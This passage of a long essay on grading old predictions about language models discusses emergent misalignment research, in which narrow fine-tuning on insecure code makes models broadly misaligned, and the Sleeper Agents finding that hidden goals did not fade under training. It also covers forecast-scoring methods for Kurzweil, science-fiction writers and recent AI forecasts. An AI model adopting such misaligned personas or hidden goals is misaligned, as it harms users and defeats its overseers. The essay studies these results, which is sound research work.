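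In a later OpenAI paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues looked inside GPT-4o for patterns of activity that changed with this kind of training. The pattern that best controlled the misbehaviour was also active on quotes from morally dubious characters in the text the model had learned from. Artificially strengthening this pattern made a normal model misaligned. This internal evidence supports the idea of a character more directly than the offensive answers do, because a general tendency towards harmful output could also have produced those answers.

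The post's writer acknowledges that it is always easy to claim in retrospect that something was obvious. Users of simulator theory could have run the experiment at least a year earlier, but none found and published the effect before Betley's team did. Members of the team had read Janus but had not set out to test the theory. The writer thinks this makes the evidence more convincing, because it came from people who weren't looking for support. This addresses the concern that the team chose an experiment to favor the theory, but not the concern that the theory's users chose their reading after seeing the result.

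That worry is serious because the post's list of suspects could also have explained the opposite result. If the models had stayed polite after training on insecure code, a user of the metaphor could have said they were playing the lecturer's assistant. The writer gives the troll a probability of no more than about 20 per cent, which happens to match the rate of bad answers on the selected questions, but gave that figure after the rate was known.

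A follow-up experiment leaves similar room for reinterpretation. Researchers trained models on dangerous advice and labelled each example as coming from a user in Singapore. The post considers two readings, that the assistant dislikes Singaporeans and that Singaporeans like danger. The model's written reasoning favoured the second, and the post then suggests why this would have been the smaller change for a helpful assistant. That explanation may be right, but it was not a forecast because it came after the result.

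### What the earlier text says

To show that the effect was foreseeable, the 2026 post quotes its writer's earlier *Goodbye, Shoggoth* (Dearnaley, 2024), published in January 2024, 13 months before the experiment. *Goodbye, Shoggoth* compares a base model to a stage and the characters in its output to animatronic dolls. The quoted passage concerns *reinforcement learning*, a form of post-training in which the model produces answers and a scoring system rewards the ones it rates highly. It warns that a model has already learned every human trick of deceit and flattery, and that training will reward the tricks that fool the raters.

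After the quotation, the 2026 post continues with "In other words" and says that a narrowly misaligned psychopath does not exist, so narrow training will cause broad misalignment. A reader could easily take this for a paraphrase of the older text. The steps compare as follows:

| Step in the argument | In the January 2024 text? |
|---|---|
| A base model has learned deceit and manipulation from human writing | Yes |
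| Its sources include psychopaths and fictional villains | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning rewards tricks that win over the raters | Yes |
| The resulting assistant may be partly psychopathic | Yes, as a risk |
| Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour spreads to unrelated topics | No |
| This can happen without reinforcement learning | No |

The fifth row is the finding itself, which first appears in the 2026 gloss. The sixth row matters because Betley's team used *supervised fine-tuning* rather than reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate fixed examples. The 2024 text presents this method as the safer alternative if people write the examples carefully.

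Two other passages in *Goodbye, Shoggoth* come closer to Betley's experiment than the one the 2026 post quotes. The first describes a hypothetical model trained on all of 4chan, a forum known for trolling. If a user gives this model the start of an academic paper, it might continue with shock images or academic trolling. The behaviour spreads to a new setting, but the training is not narrow, because 4chan covers countless topics, and *Goodbye, Shoggoth* lists this as one of several possible outcomes. The second passage describes a hypothetical model whose training replies were all written by Stephen King, which makes him the hidden author of nearly every answer. There, *Goodbye, Shoggoth* warns that "even small flaws in the training set" can have very noticeable effects. A reader could have combined that warning with the remarks about psychopaths and arrived at Betley's experiment, but nobody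 published that combination in time.

A grader should therefore credit the 2024 text with useful premises but not with the forecast. The text also made a prediction that the 2026 post leaves out: if a model came to hide a secret goal during training, the goal would fade as training went on, because the network had no use for it. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, tested this in an appendix and found no noticeable fading at the setting tried. The writer honestly recorded this result in a later footnote, which suggests that the original argument was too simple or that researchers need to find a way to speed up the fading. A score that counts the psychopaths but leaves out the prediction about the fading goal would still be too high.

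### The persona selection model

Anthropic published its own version of the idea in February 2026 as *The persona selection model*. It proposes that a model learns to play many characters while learning to predict text, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this account, when further training rewards a behaviour, the model shifts towards the kind of character who would behave that way. Anthropic uses this to explain results that were already known, including emergent misalignment.

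The proposal could in principle be shown to be wrong. It implies that the reason a training example suggests for a behaviour should matter as well as the behaviour, so two data sets with identical replies but different requests should have different effects. Betley's control with the security class had already confirmed one case of this, so that result supports the proposal but does not test a new prediction. A strong version of the proposal, on which all of an assistant's goals belong to the character it plays, would be hard to defend if researchers found the network pursuing a goal that no character in the text had. Anthropic leaves open how complete the account is and whether it will still hold as companies do more post-training. This caution is reasonable, but it means that a single contrary result need not count against the proposal.

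The character metaphor lacks a way to decide in advance which character a set of training examples suggests. An experimenter could show the examples to 50 people who don't know about the planned test and ask them to describe the sort of person who would write the replies. Other people would use only those descriptions to predict how the trained model will answer questions on unrelated topics. The experimenter would then train the model. If the predictions were no more accurate than assuming the average change seen in earlier experiments, the metaphor would have added nothing to the forecast.

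### Impossible languages

In a New York Times essay of March 2023, Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that ChatGPT and similar programs can learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages "with equal facility". Other people could test this claim without first deciding what a metaphor meant. An impossible language is one that children supposedly could not acquire in the normal way, for instance because one of its rules depends on counting words. The three writers thought that people have an inborn grammar that excludes such languages, and that the programs have no such grammar.

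Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They altered English texts to create artificial languages, then trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on each one. They scrambled the words of every sentence in some languages and reversed part of the sentence in others. In the subtlest ones, they put a marker showing whether a verb was singular or plural exactly four words or tokens after the verb.

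They measured learning by *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. For a text of *N* tokens to which the model gave probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, with *n* = *N*, it is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*N*).

A model that gives every token a probability of one-quarter has a perplexity of 4. If GPT-2 learned all the languages equally well, its perplexity should have fallen at the same rate on each. It fell fastest on normal English and much more slowly on the badly scrambled languages. For the counting languages the difference was smaller, but the models still predicted the marker less well when they had to count.

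Taken literally, "equal facility" was wrong for these models. But this doesn't show that GPT-2 shares a human bias towards possible languages. Scrambling a sentence destroys the patterns between neighbouring words, so even a crude program that only counts word pairs would do worse on the result. In 2025 the linguist Tim Hunter raised a more specific objection, arguing that a proper test would compare a rule that counts words with one that depends on phrases, the nested groups of words that make up a sentence. That is Chomsky's main contrast, but in the ordinary version of Kallini's marker languages, the marker comes straight after the verb, and a learner can master that without knowing anything about phrases.

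Two further studies from 2025 used more languages and reached different conclusions. In *Anything Goes?*, Xiulin Yang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 12 natural languages and on altered, "impossible" versions of them. GPT-2 mostly learned each real language more easily than its impossible versions, but it learned some impossible languages more easily than some real ones. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Imry Ziv and colleagues tried a wider range of languages and alterations. They found that in most cases GPT-2 learned a real language and its altered version about equally easily, and that no measure cleanly separated possible from impossible languages.

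The disagreement is mostly about which languages to include and what counts as a difference, and the 2023 essay specified neither. Its writers had not agreed to Kallini's test. A defender can say that they meant the subtler cases, or that "facility" referred to what a model can eventually learn rather than how fast it learns. Ziv's results give the first reply some support. That reply is also less suspicious than a reading nobody had mentioned until the experiment was over, because Chomsky had given examples of counting rules long before 2023.

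### Predictions that rivals signed in advance

Researchers on consciousness have tried to prevent this sort of dispute by having rival theorists agree on the test. The Cogitate Consortium brought together supporters of two theories. Supporters of *integrated information theory* think consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another, and they locate it mainly towards the back of the cortex. Supporters of *global neuronal workspace theory* think a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex at the front playing a central part. The theorists agreed on predictions, the consortium preregistered them, and researchers from neither camp collected the data.

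The consortium showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and recorded their brain activity by three methods. It published the results in *Nature* in 2025.

| Question | Integrated information | Global workspace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read off what the person sees? | At the back, and adding the front does not help | At the front as well | The kind of picture showed up in both places, but its orientation only at the back |
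| How long does the activity last? | As long as the picture | A burst when it appears and another when it vanishes | Some areas at the back stayed active; the front generally lacked the second burst |
| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts | Front and back, briefly | Some brief links between front and back; no lasting synchrony at the back |

The experiment therefore failed to find something that each theory's supporters had predicted beforehand, but neither group gave up its theory. Supporters of the workspace theory suggested that viewers may not have been conscious of the moment when a picture vanished, since nothing in their task depended on it. Supporters of integrated information theory pointed out that the electrodes covered only part of the relevant areas and could have missed the synchrony. Researchers could test these auxiliary assumptions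 by making the disappearance matter to the task and by placing more electrodes at the back of the brain.

In September 2023, after the consortium had presented its first results, more than 100 researchers outside it signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. They complained, among other things, that the experiment had tested predictions made by particular theorists that did not follow from the theory's core. Many other researchers thought the label unfair. The complaint about predictions applies more strongly to metaphors, because the link between "simulator" and any particular result is looser than the link between a mathematical theory and a brain scan. An agreement signed in advance can settle what the signatories expected, but other people who use the metaphor can still reject their reading.

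For emergent misalignment, it is too late to ask people to sign anything.

### Asking a model that has not seen the result

Bayesian reasoning has a difficulty with evidence that everyone already has, which philosophers call the *problem of old evidence*. The philosopher Clark Glymour described it in 1980. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a hypothesis *H* after learning the evidence *E* is

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) P(*H*) / P(*E*).

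Someone who already knows evidence *E* gives it a probability of 1, whether or not they assume hypothesis *H*, so by Bayes' theorem *E* does not change the probability of *H*. Yet old evidence can support a theory, as Mercury's orbit supported Einstein's. One answer, Worrall's idea of use-novelty, is to ask whether people needed the evidence to build the theory. Another is to ask how probable *E* would have seemed to someone who did not know it, but Fischhoff's experiments suggest that people who know an outcome are bad at judging this.

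A commenter on LessWrong proposed using language models instead of people, who cannot fully forget a fact or prove that they have never come across it. A model trained only on texts from before the Battle of Waterloo has no information about Napoleon's defeat there. The experimenter can ask it for forecasts, or show it the same evidence in different orders to see whether the order matters. A group at the University of Zurich announced models of this kind in 2025, and the one with the earliest cutoff was trained on text from before 1913.

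For the simulator metaphor, the model's training data would have to end after Janus's post of September 2022 and before Betley's paper of February 2025. Some existing models, such as Llama 3.1, meet this condition. Meta gave the end of 2023 as the limit of its training data. Even if that limit is wrong, an original copy cannot contain Betley's result, because Meta released the weights in July 2024.

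An experimenter could describe the insecure-code training to this model and ask for the probability of each outcome on a list that includes false ones, as in the survey of researchers. The experimenter would ask many times with Janus's post in the prompt, many times with a text that explains language models as autocomplete, and many times with neither. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model gives broad misalignment a 30 per cent chance after reading Janus's post and 10 per cent after reading the autocomplete text. The observed broad misalignment would then favour Janus's post by a Bayes factor of 3. If the answers after reading Janus's post ranged from 2 to 80 per cent depending on small changes in the wording, that range would directly measure how elastic the metaphor is.

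The main danger is *leakage*, when information about the result reaches a model that is not supposed to have it. In an accidental example from the 2026 post, the writer described the insecure-code scenario to Claude without naming the experiment and asked what might motivate such an assistant. Claude gave seven possible motives, from teaching to sabotage, much like the writer's own list. It did not appear to recognise the scenario until the writer mentioned emergent misalignment. Claude had been trained on text about the experiment, so we cannot tell from its list what an uninformed reader would have inferred.

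Old weights prevent this kind of leakage, but it may still occur in a model newly trained on old text. Web pages can have wrong dates, and people edit them years later. An editor's introduction to a collection of letters from 1812 may mention how the war ended. One reader of the Waterloo proposal worried about the fake newspapers used to give a model false beliefs. If another model trained on the real outcome writes them, it may leave traces that distinguish them from genuine ones. An experimenter can also give the answer away in the question, for example by asking whether insecure code might make a model praise Nazis.

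Even without leakage, the model's answer is only one interpretation of the metaphor. Llama 3.1 may reason badly about an unfamiliar experiment, so a low probability could mean either that the metaphor did not imply the result or that the model failed to work out the implication. To tell these apart, the experimenter could first test whether the model can derive results from the same period that followed from well-understood theories.

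## Rules for grading old statements, with a worked scorecard

Until someone tries the metaphors on a model that has not been given the results, graders have to rely on their own reading of old texts. People have already graded many technology forecasts this way, most of them worded as loosely as the metaphors. Those graders had to decide what counted as a forecast, who should judge it, and what to do when the judges could not tell whether it had come true.

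### Alchemy in 1965

One of these old texts, a combative 1965 paper by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, was built around a comparison of AI research to alchemy. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) assessed it along with four other texts in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They chose the five for their fame and judged Dreyfus themselves, so their case studies can't show how accurate such texts usually are.

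Armstrong and colleagues found Dreyfus largely right. He expected the optimism of 1965 to fade, thought decent chess computers were a long way off, and said computers could not deal with the ambiguity of human language. But he went too far when he wrote that the limit of what computers could do might be near, and that nobody could do anything directly towards building intelligent machines. By 2014 computers could beat everyone at chess and had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Dreyfus later said he had never claimed these achievements were impossible. Armstrong and colleagues disregarded this because the 1965 text strongly suggests a limit.

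They were right to hold him to the old text, but some of his good marks may not last. Dreyfus gave no deadline for the claim about ambiguity. Computer systems have since done well on the Winograd questions, which depend on ambiguous pronouns, so a grader today would probably give that claim a lower mark. A reader of *AI prediction case study 2*, which presents the same assessment of Dreyfus, remarked that "never" is testable but "ever" isn't. Bender and Koller's claim about sums is a "never" claim.

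Armstrong and colleagues also extracted three predictions from the intuitions behind John Searle's Chinese room argument, though Searle had not meant to make any. In the argument, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions. Searle concluded in 1980 that a computer running the same instructions would not understand Chinese either, but he said this put no limit on how well the computer could perform. One of the three predictions was that the AI of Searle's day, which relied on hand-written symbols and rules, would not succeed. Armstrong and colleagues marked it correct.

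But they already knew researchers had moved away from that kind of AI. Someone reading Searle in 1980 could just as well have inferred that a program without understanding would never translate a newspaper. Armstrong and colleagues advise graders to look for the most reasonable falsifiable version of an argument, but Fischhoff's students could not ignore a known outcome even when he asked them to, and graders probably can't either. The people who extract a prediction should therefore not have seen the result.

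Reputation can mislead a grader too. The computer scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth AI workshop made much worse predictions than Dreyfus, despite having much better credentials. Armstrong and colleagues suggest hiding the author's name, or imagining that the prediction came from the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber and checking that the verdict stays the same. For metaphors, it would also help to remove the slogan, because judges who see the word "parrot" may grade according to which side they think they are on.

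### One set of verdicts, four success rates

Armstrong and colleagues had outside judges grade the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions. Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, and they split that description into 172 statements. According to *Assessing Kurzweil*, they looked for volunteers on LessWrong and on a Reddit forum about the future. Eighteen people offered and nine took part. Each received the statements in a different random order, so that people who stopped early would not all have marked the same ones. One volunteer marked all 172, and the others marked about 45 each. A prediction counted as true if it had come true by 2011.

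The nine volunteers gave 531 verdicts: 146 "true", 82 "weakly true", 73 "weakly false", 172 "false" and 58 that they could not classify. Kurzweil's success rate depends on how a grader counts these verdicts.

| Method of counting | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Only "true" is a success | 27% |
| "Weakly true" is also a success, and unclassified verdicts are failures | 43% |
| "Weakly true" is also a success, and unclassified verdicts are left out | 48% |
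| "Weakly true" and unclassified verdicts are both successes | 54% |

Armstrong and colleagues used the second method and reported 42 per cent, which they got by adding rounded figures. None of the four methods is absurd, and a grader who chose among them after seeing the verdicts could make Kurzweil look either poor or slightly better than even. Kurzweil scored himself far higher. *Assessing Kurzweil* cites two assessments in which he gave himself 102 out of 108 (94 per cent) and 127 out of 147 (86 per cent).

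A second group of volunteers, from the website Youtopia, rated only 30 per cent of the statements true or weakly true. Armstrong and colleagues trust this result less because they had not blinded or randomised the exercise. Still, the 13-point gap shows that a score can depend a lot on who judges the statements.

Even identical totals would not prove that two judges agree, since each could mark half the statements true and pick opposite halves. A grader has to compare their verdicts statement by statement and allow for luck. Suppose two judges each mark 90 per cent of a list false without reading it. They will still agree on about 82 per cent of the statements (0.9² + 0.1²). The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960. If *a* is the share of statements on which the judges agree and *c* is the share expected by chance, Cohen's kappa is

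(*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*).

Kappa is 1 when judges agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. Two judges who agree on 90 per cent of this list have a kappa of only 0.44.

In a follow-up on Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, 34 volunteers graded much more harshly. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 12 per cent of the verdicts were "true", 12 per cent "weakly true" and 52 per cent "false". *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* told volunteers to judge only accuracy and ignore how specific or trivial a prediction was, so that a prediction that people will breathe oxygen would count as true.

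This instruction spares judges a difficult decision, but anyone could then get a perfect score by predicting only the obvious. Armstrong and colleagues thought Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 were specific enough to make his success rate impressive, but admitted that this was hard to judge in hindsight.

### Three novelists

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to study forecasters who had not become famous by being right. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because he remembered that people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes how he had the consultancy Arb Research grade them. Arb left out their novels and stories, collected 475 files containing about a third of their non-fiction, and searched the files for predictions by computer and by hand.

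Arb and its contractors marked hundreds of predictions as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. They also rated difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prescient statement with no trend to support it. Karnofsky's success rates leave out the ambiguous predictions. For predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, the last two columns below show the success rates if ambiguous predictions count as wrong or as right.

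| Author | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Ambiguous left out | Ambiguous wrong | Ambiguous right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 56% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 54% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 39% |

Clarke scores higher than Asimov unless ambiguous predictions count as right, in which case Asimov scores higher. Heinlein comes last every time. Karnofsky ranked Asimov first because Asimov's correct predictions seemed less obvious than Clarke's. Asimov had only ten difficult predictions about technology with a definite date, of which five were right, one was wrong and four were ambiguous. He scores 83 per cent on these if the ambiguous ones are left out and 50 per cent if they count as wrong.

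Arb's published data sheet shows how hard the individual decisions were. Clarke wrote in a 1986 book that "we should start worrying about a higher level of values" now that the military was paying for robots. Arb marked this correct, with the note "almost too vague to mean anything". It marked a statement about television from the same book as ambiguous because the wording made it "essentially unfalsifiable". A fixed rule for vague statements would have treated the two alike, and might have excluded the first as advice.

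Splitting a sentence into separate predictions can also change a score. In one sentence, Clarke listed jobs that robots would hold by 2019. Arb scored each job separately, marking four correct (undersea explorers, construction workers, crime fighters and nuclear plant inspectors) and "cybernetic companions" incorrect.

Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb gave each one the average time span of the same author's dated predictions. Clarke wrote around 1960 that the time "will certainly come" when surgeons could operate on patients a world away. Arb added 37 years to set a deadline of 1997, and marked the prediction incorrect. In 2001, surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg. Arb might have marked Clarke down even with a later deadline, because it described remote surgery as "rare and dodgy" in its note.

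Arb offered $5 for every cell of the data sheet that it corrected after a complaint. One reader complained about Heinlein's forecast that a continent-wide electronic "brain" would control all aircraft, which Arb had marked correct, apparently because planes have autopilots. The reader thought the forecast was wrong, and Arb agreed to change the mark to ambiguous. Karnofsky, who paid for the study, also disagreed with some of the marks.

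A panel can settle such disagreements by averaging its grades, but the average needs care. Open Philanthropy describes a study in which eight experts graded 100 forecasts from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. On the scale of 1 to 5, 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good one that had come true, 3 "Not Yet", and 5 "What were they thinking?" About 45 per cent of the forecasts averaged 2 or lower, which counted as accurate.

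The scale combines two questions that a grader should ask separately, whether a forecast came true and how impressive it was. Suppose four of eight experts give a forecast 1 and the other four give it 3. The average is 2, so it counts as accurate, although half the panel says it has not happened. If seven experts give another forecast 2 and one gives it 3, the average is 2.125 and it counts as inaccurate, although seven of them say it has come true.

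### Recent forecasts about AI

Taylor's yearly collection has 12 forecasts about 2025. She marks one correct, one partly correct and ten false, with varying confidence. Nine of the false forecasts overestimated AI, and the tenth, her own, underestimated it.

Taylor calls this set of predictions a convenience sample, and warns that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to think AI will soon be impressive. People who expected an ordinary year had less reason to announce it, so the sample is weak evidence that people in general overestimated AI in 2025. Collections of statements about parrots and autocomplete have a similar problem, because the statements people remember are usually those that later looked prophetic or foolish.

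Taylor's verdicts also show that graders can reinterpret a forecast just as forecasters can. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that AI would be writing 90 per cent of the code within three to six months. Taylor marked this false "in the relevant sense" and rejected the number of lines as a measure. She may be right that it is a poor measure of programming work, but the forecast, as she quotes it, has no stated measure, so her verdict depends on one she chose. Only one of the 12 forecasts included a numerical probability. Aidan McLau gave a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. None did, so his Brier score is 0.36.

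In 2026, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo graded the predictions for 2025 in AI 2027, a scenario they had written with others. Grading a single text avoided the problem of a convenience sample. They estimated that progress on the quantities it forecast was at very roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and found most of its qualitative predictions on schedule. Like Kurzweil, they were judging their own work, but their result was less flattering.

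Reporting a pace preserves information that a verdict of right or wrong loses. If someone forecasts that a test score will rise from 60 to 80 and it reaches 73, the forecast is wrong, but the score has made 65 per cent of the predicted rise. This works only for statements with numbers, so it can't be used for most claims that language models are parrots.

### Language models as graders

In August, Planned Obsolescence (2026) graded ten forecasts, including the one about text adventures mentioned earlier with the Marcus–Brundage bet. In January the blogger had chosen an easier and a harder task in each of five fields, giving each easier task an 80 per cent chance of being done in 2026 and each harder one a 20 per cent chance. The blogger had two language models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol, do much of the grading.

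One easier task was to organise a child's birthday party. Fable answered that an AI had probably done this already without anyone documenting it, while Sol answered that probably none had. The blogger leaned towards Sol but graded it "unclear". Fable also counted a coherent four-minute film as done at first, but when the blogger asked for the best examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming. A grader who uses a language model should therefore ask for a specific case that a person can check, rather than just a verdict.

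In January, the blogger gave AI a 20 per cent chance of writing a paper fit for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August, AI agents had answered more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, but several people doubted that the agents could explain the work well enough to write the paper. The blogger called the forecast ambiguous but "beaten in spirit", having thought mostly about the mathematics when making it. That is a fair report of what the blogger had in mind, but the written forecast was about a paper, so it stays open until the end of the year. A claim about the mathematics alone would have to be dated August.

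Language models could be most useful for finding predictions, because people take weeks to search a large body of text. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer tested this on a newspaper article by Asimov. OpenAI's GPT-4o found from 6 to 17 predictions in different runs, even with its temperature at 0. The reasoning model o1 varied less, finding 12 to 17. In a representative run, the model listed 15 predictions, and Spicer could match ten of them with Arb's list of 14. The model had missed the other four on Arb's list or merged them with others.

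For seven of the ten matched predictions, the model gave the same score as Arb. If both had used the three possible scores equally often, a third of their scores would agree by chance and kappa would be 0.55. With only ten predictions, the result is compatible with a true rate of agreement from about 35 to 93 per cent. Spicer had also adjusted the instructions to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's, so their agreement is not independent evidence that either was right.

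A person could have a model search for metaphors several times, combine the lists and check every item against the source. Leakage remains a danger when a model derives predictions from a metaphor, because even a model with old training data may have read years of argument about whether language models are parrots.

### Seven rules

These gradings suggest the following rules for scoring what somebody once wrote about language models:

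1. The statement has a date before the result, and the grader uses the wording from that date.
2. It names a class of systems and an outcome that an observer could check.
3. The grader takes every such statement from a defined body of text, such as one paper or everything a person posted in a given year.
4. If the author did not state the prediction outright, people who do not know the result derive it.
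5. At least one rival metaphor implies a different result.
6. The grader decides how to treat ambiguous statements before marking any of them, and reports how many there were.
7. A later reinterpretation counts as a new claim, starting from the day somebody published it.

The rule about rivals applies when graders are scoring a metaphor. If the autocomplete, parrot and simulator metaphors all imply that a model will write fluent English, its fluency is not evidence for one over the others, though it can still count towards a person's record. When nobody has written down what a rival implied, graders can use Arb's difficulty scale as a rough substitute, but it works less well because they have to remember how surprising something used to be.

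Graders should also publish their data so that others can find errors that no rule about forecasts would catch, such as spreadsheet mistakes. Armstrong and Sotala concluded in 2012 that experts and non-experts make indistinguishable predictions about when human-level AI will arrive, and their 2014 paper with ÓhÉigeartaigh repeats this. Grace's *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) traced the finding to a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her.

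### Four statements under the rules

The table below applies the rules to four statements from earlier sections: Bender and Koller's claim about "three plus five", nostalgebraist's ceiling on larger models, Marcus and Davis's grape juice prompt, and the passage from *Goodbye, Shoggoth* that its writer later cited for simulator theory. It leaves out two rules that none of the four can satisfy. One requires grading every statement in a defined body of text, but these four were hand-picked. The other requires deciding how to treat ambiguity before knowing whom the decision helps, which is no longer possible because all the results are public.

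| Rule | Three plus five (2020) | Ceiling (2021) | Grape juice (2020) | *Goodbye, Shoggoth* (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated before the result | Yes, for this exact prompt | Yes | No, it reports a result | Yes |
| Names systems and an outcome | Yes: "any pure LM" and a sum | Partly: larger models, but no measure of abstract reasoning | No, it covers only the GPT-3 of 2020 | Not the outcome that Betley's team found |
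| Prediction derived without knowing the result | Yes, by the authors | Yes, by the blogger | There is no prediction | No, the key step dates from 2026 |
| A rival implies otherwise | Yes, on one reading of autocomplete | Yes, the view that size brings reasoning | No | Perhaps, but nobody recorded it |
| Eligible | Yes | In part | No | No |

None of the four came with a probability, so the next table gives plain verdicts, first under the rules and then with one rule relaxed.

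| Statement | Verdict | Rule relaxed | New verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three plus five | Wrong | A later reading may replace the original one | Not refuted |
| Ceiling | Wrong, but tentative | The grader may settle an ambiguity after seeing the result | Cannot be scored |
| Grape juice | Not eligible | The statement need not name a class of systems | Wrong |
| *Goodbye, Shoggoth* | Not eligible | A later reading may replace the original one | Right |

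Bender and Koller's claim is the easiest to grade. Someone might defend it by saying that "current" limits it to models from December 2019. Under the rules, that defence would count as a separate statement with its own date, and the 2020 claim would still be wrong.

Whether the claim came before the result is less certain than the table suggests, because OpenAI had published GPT-3's results on two-digit addition two months before Bender and Koller's paper came out. The claim was wrong about GPT-3 in either case, but it counts as a failed forecast only if the result means the exact "three plus five" prompt, which people first tried on GPT-3 after the paper appeared. A grader who counts OpenAI's results would call the claim an outdated description.

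nostalgebraist's ceiling counts as wrong if it covers the systems that companies went on to build, while there is hardly anything left to test if it covers only models that differ from GPT-3 in size. Both readings are reasonable, so a grader needs to choose one without knowing the result. The table uses the first, which fits the post better, but anyone who chooses it now also knows that it makes the forecast wrong.

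Relaxing a rule produces an unfair mark for the grape juice prompt. A reader could turn GPT-3's fatal ending into a claim that later GPT models would write one too. The 2022 model's output refuted that claim, but Marcus and Davis had not made it. Their cut-and-paste explanation might support such a claim if someone who had not seen the 2022 results derived it.

The passage in *Goodbye, Shoggoth* counts as a success only if a grader reads it with the explanation its writer added in 2026. The grader can still credit that explanation as a 2026 claim if it correctly predicts the results of experiments that nobody had run when it appeared.

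Including every statement from each text would change the scorecard again. Bender and Koller's paper would add four claims that Greenblatt did not count as refuted, and nostalgebraist's post would add the forecast about Dumbledore. Marcus and Davis's list would add more than 150 continuations but no forecasts. *Goodbye, Shoggoth* would add its prediction about hidden goals, which is probably a miss.

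These four chosen statements illustrate the method but don't show which metaphor is better, even though two forecasts from people who saw the models as text predictors were wrong and none from a user of the simulator metaphor was. Under these rules a vague statement never gets a bad mark, so Bender and Koller score worse than if they had left out the arithmetic example. A grader who publishes only successes and failures rewards vagueness, and should also publish the number of statements too vague to mark.
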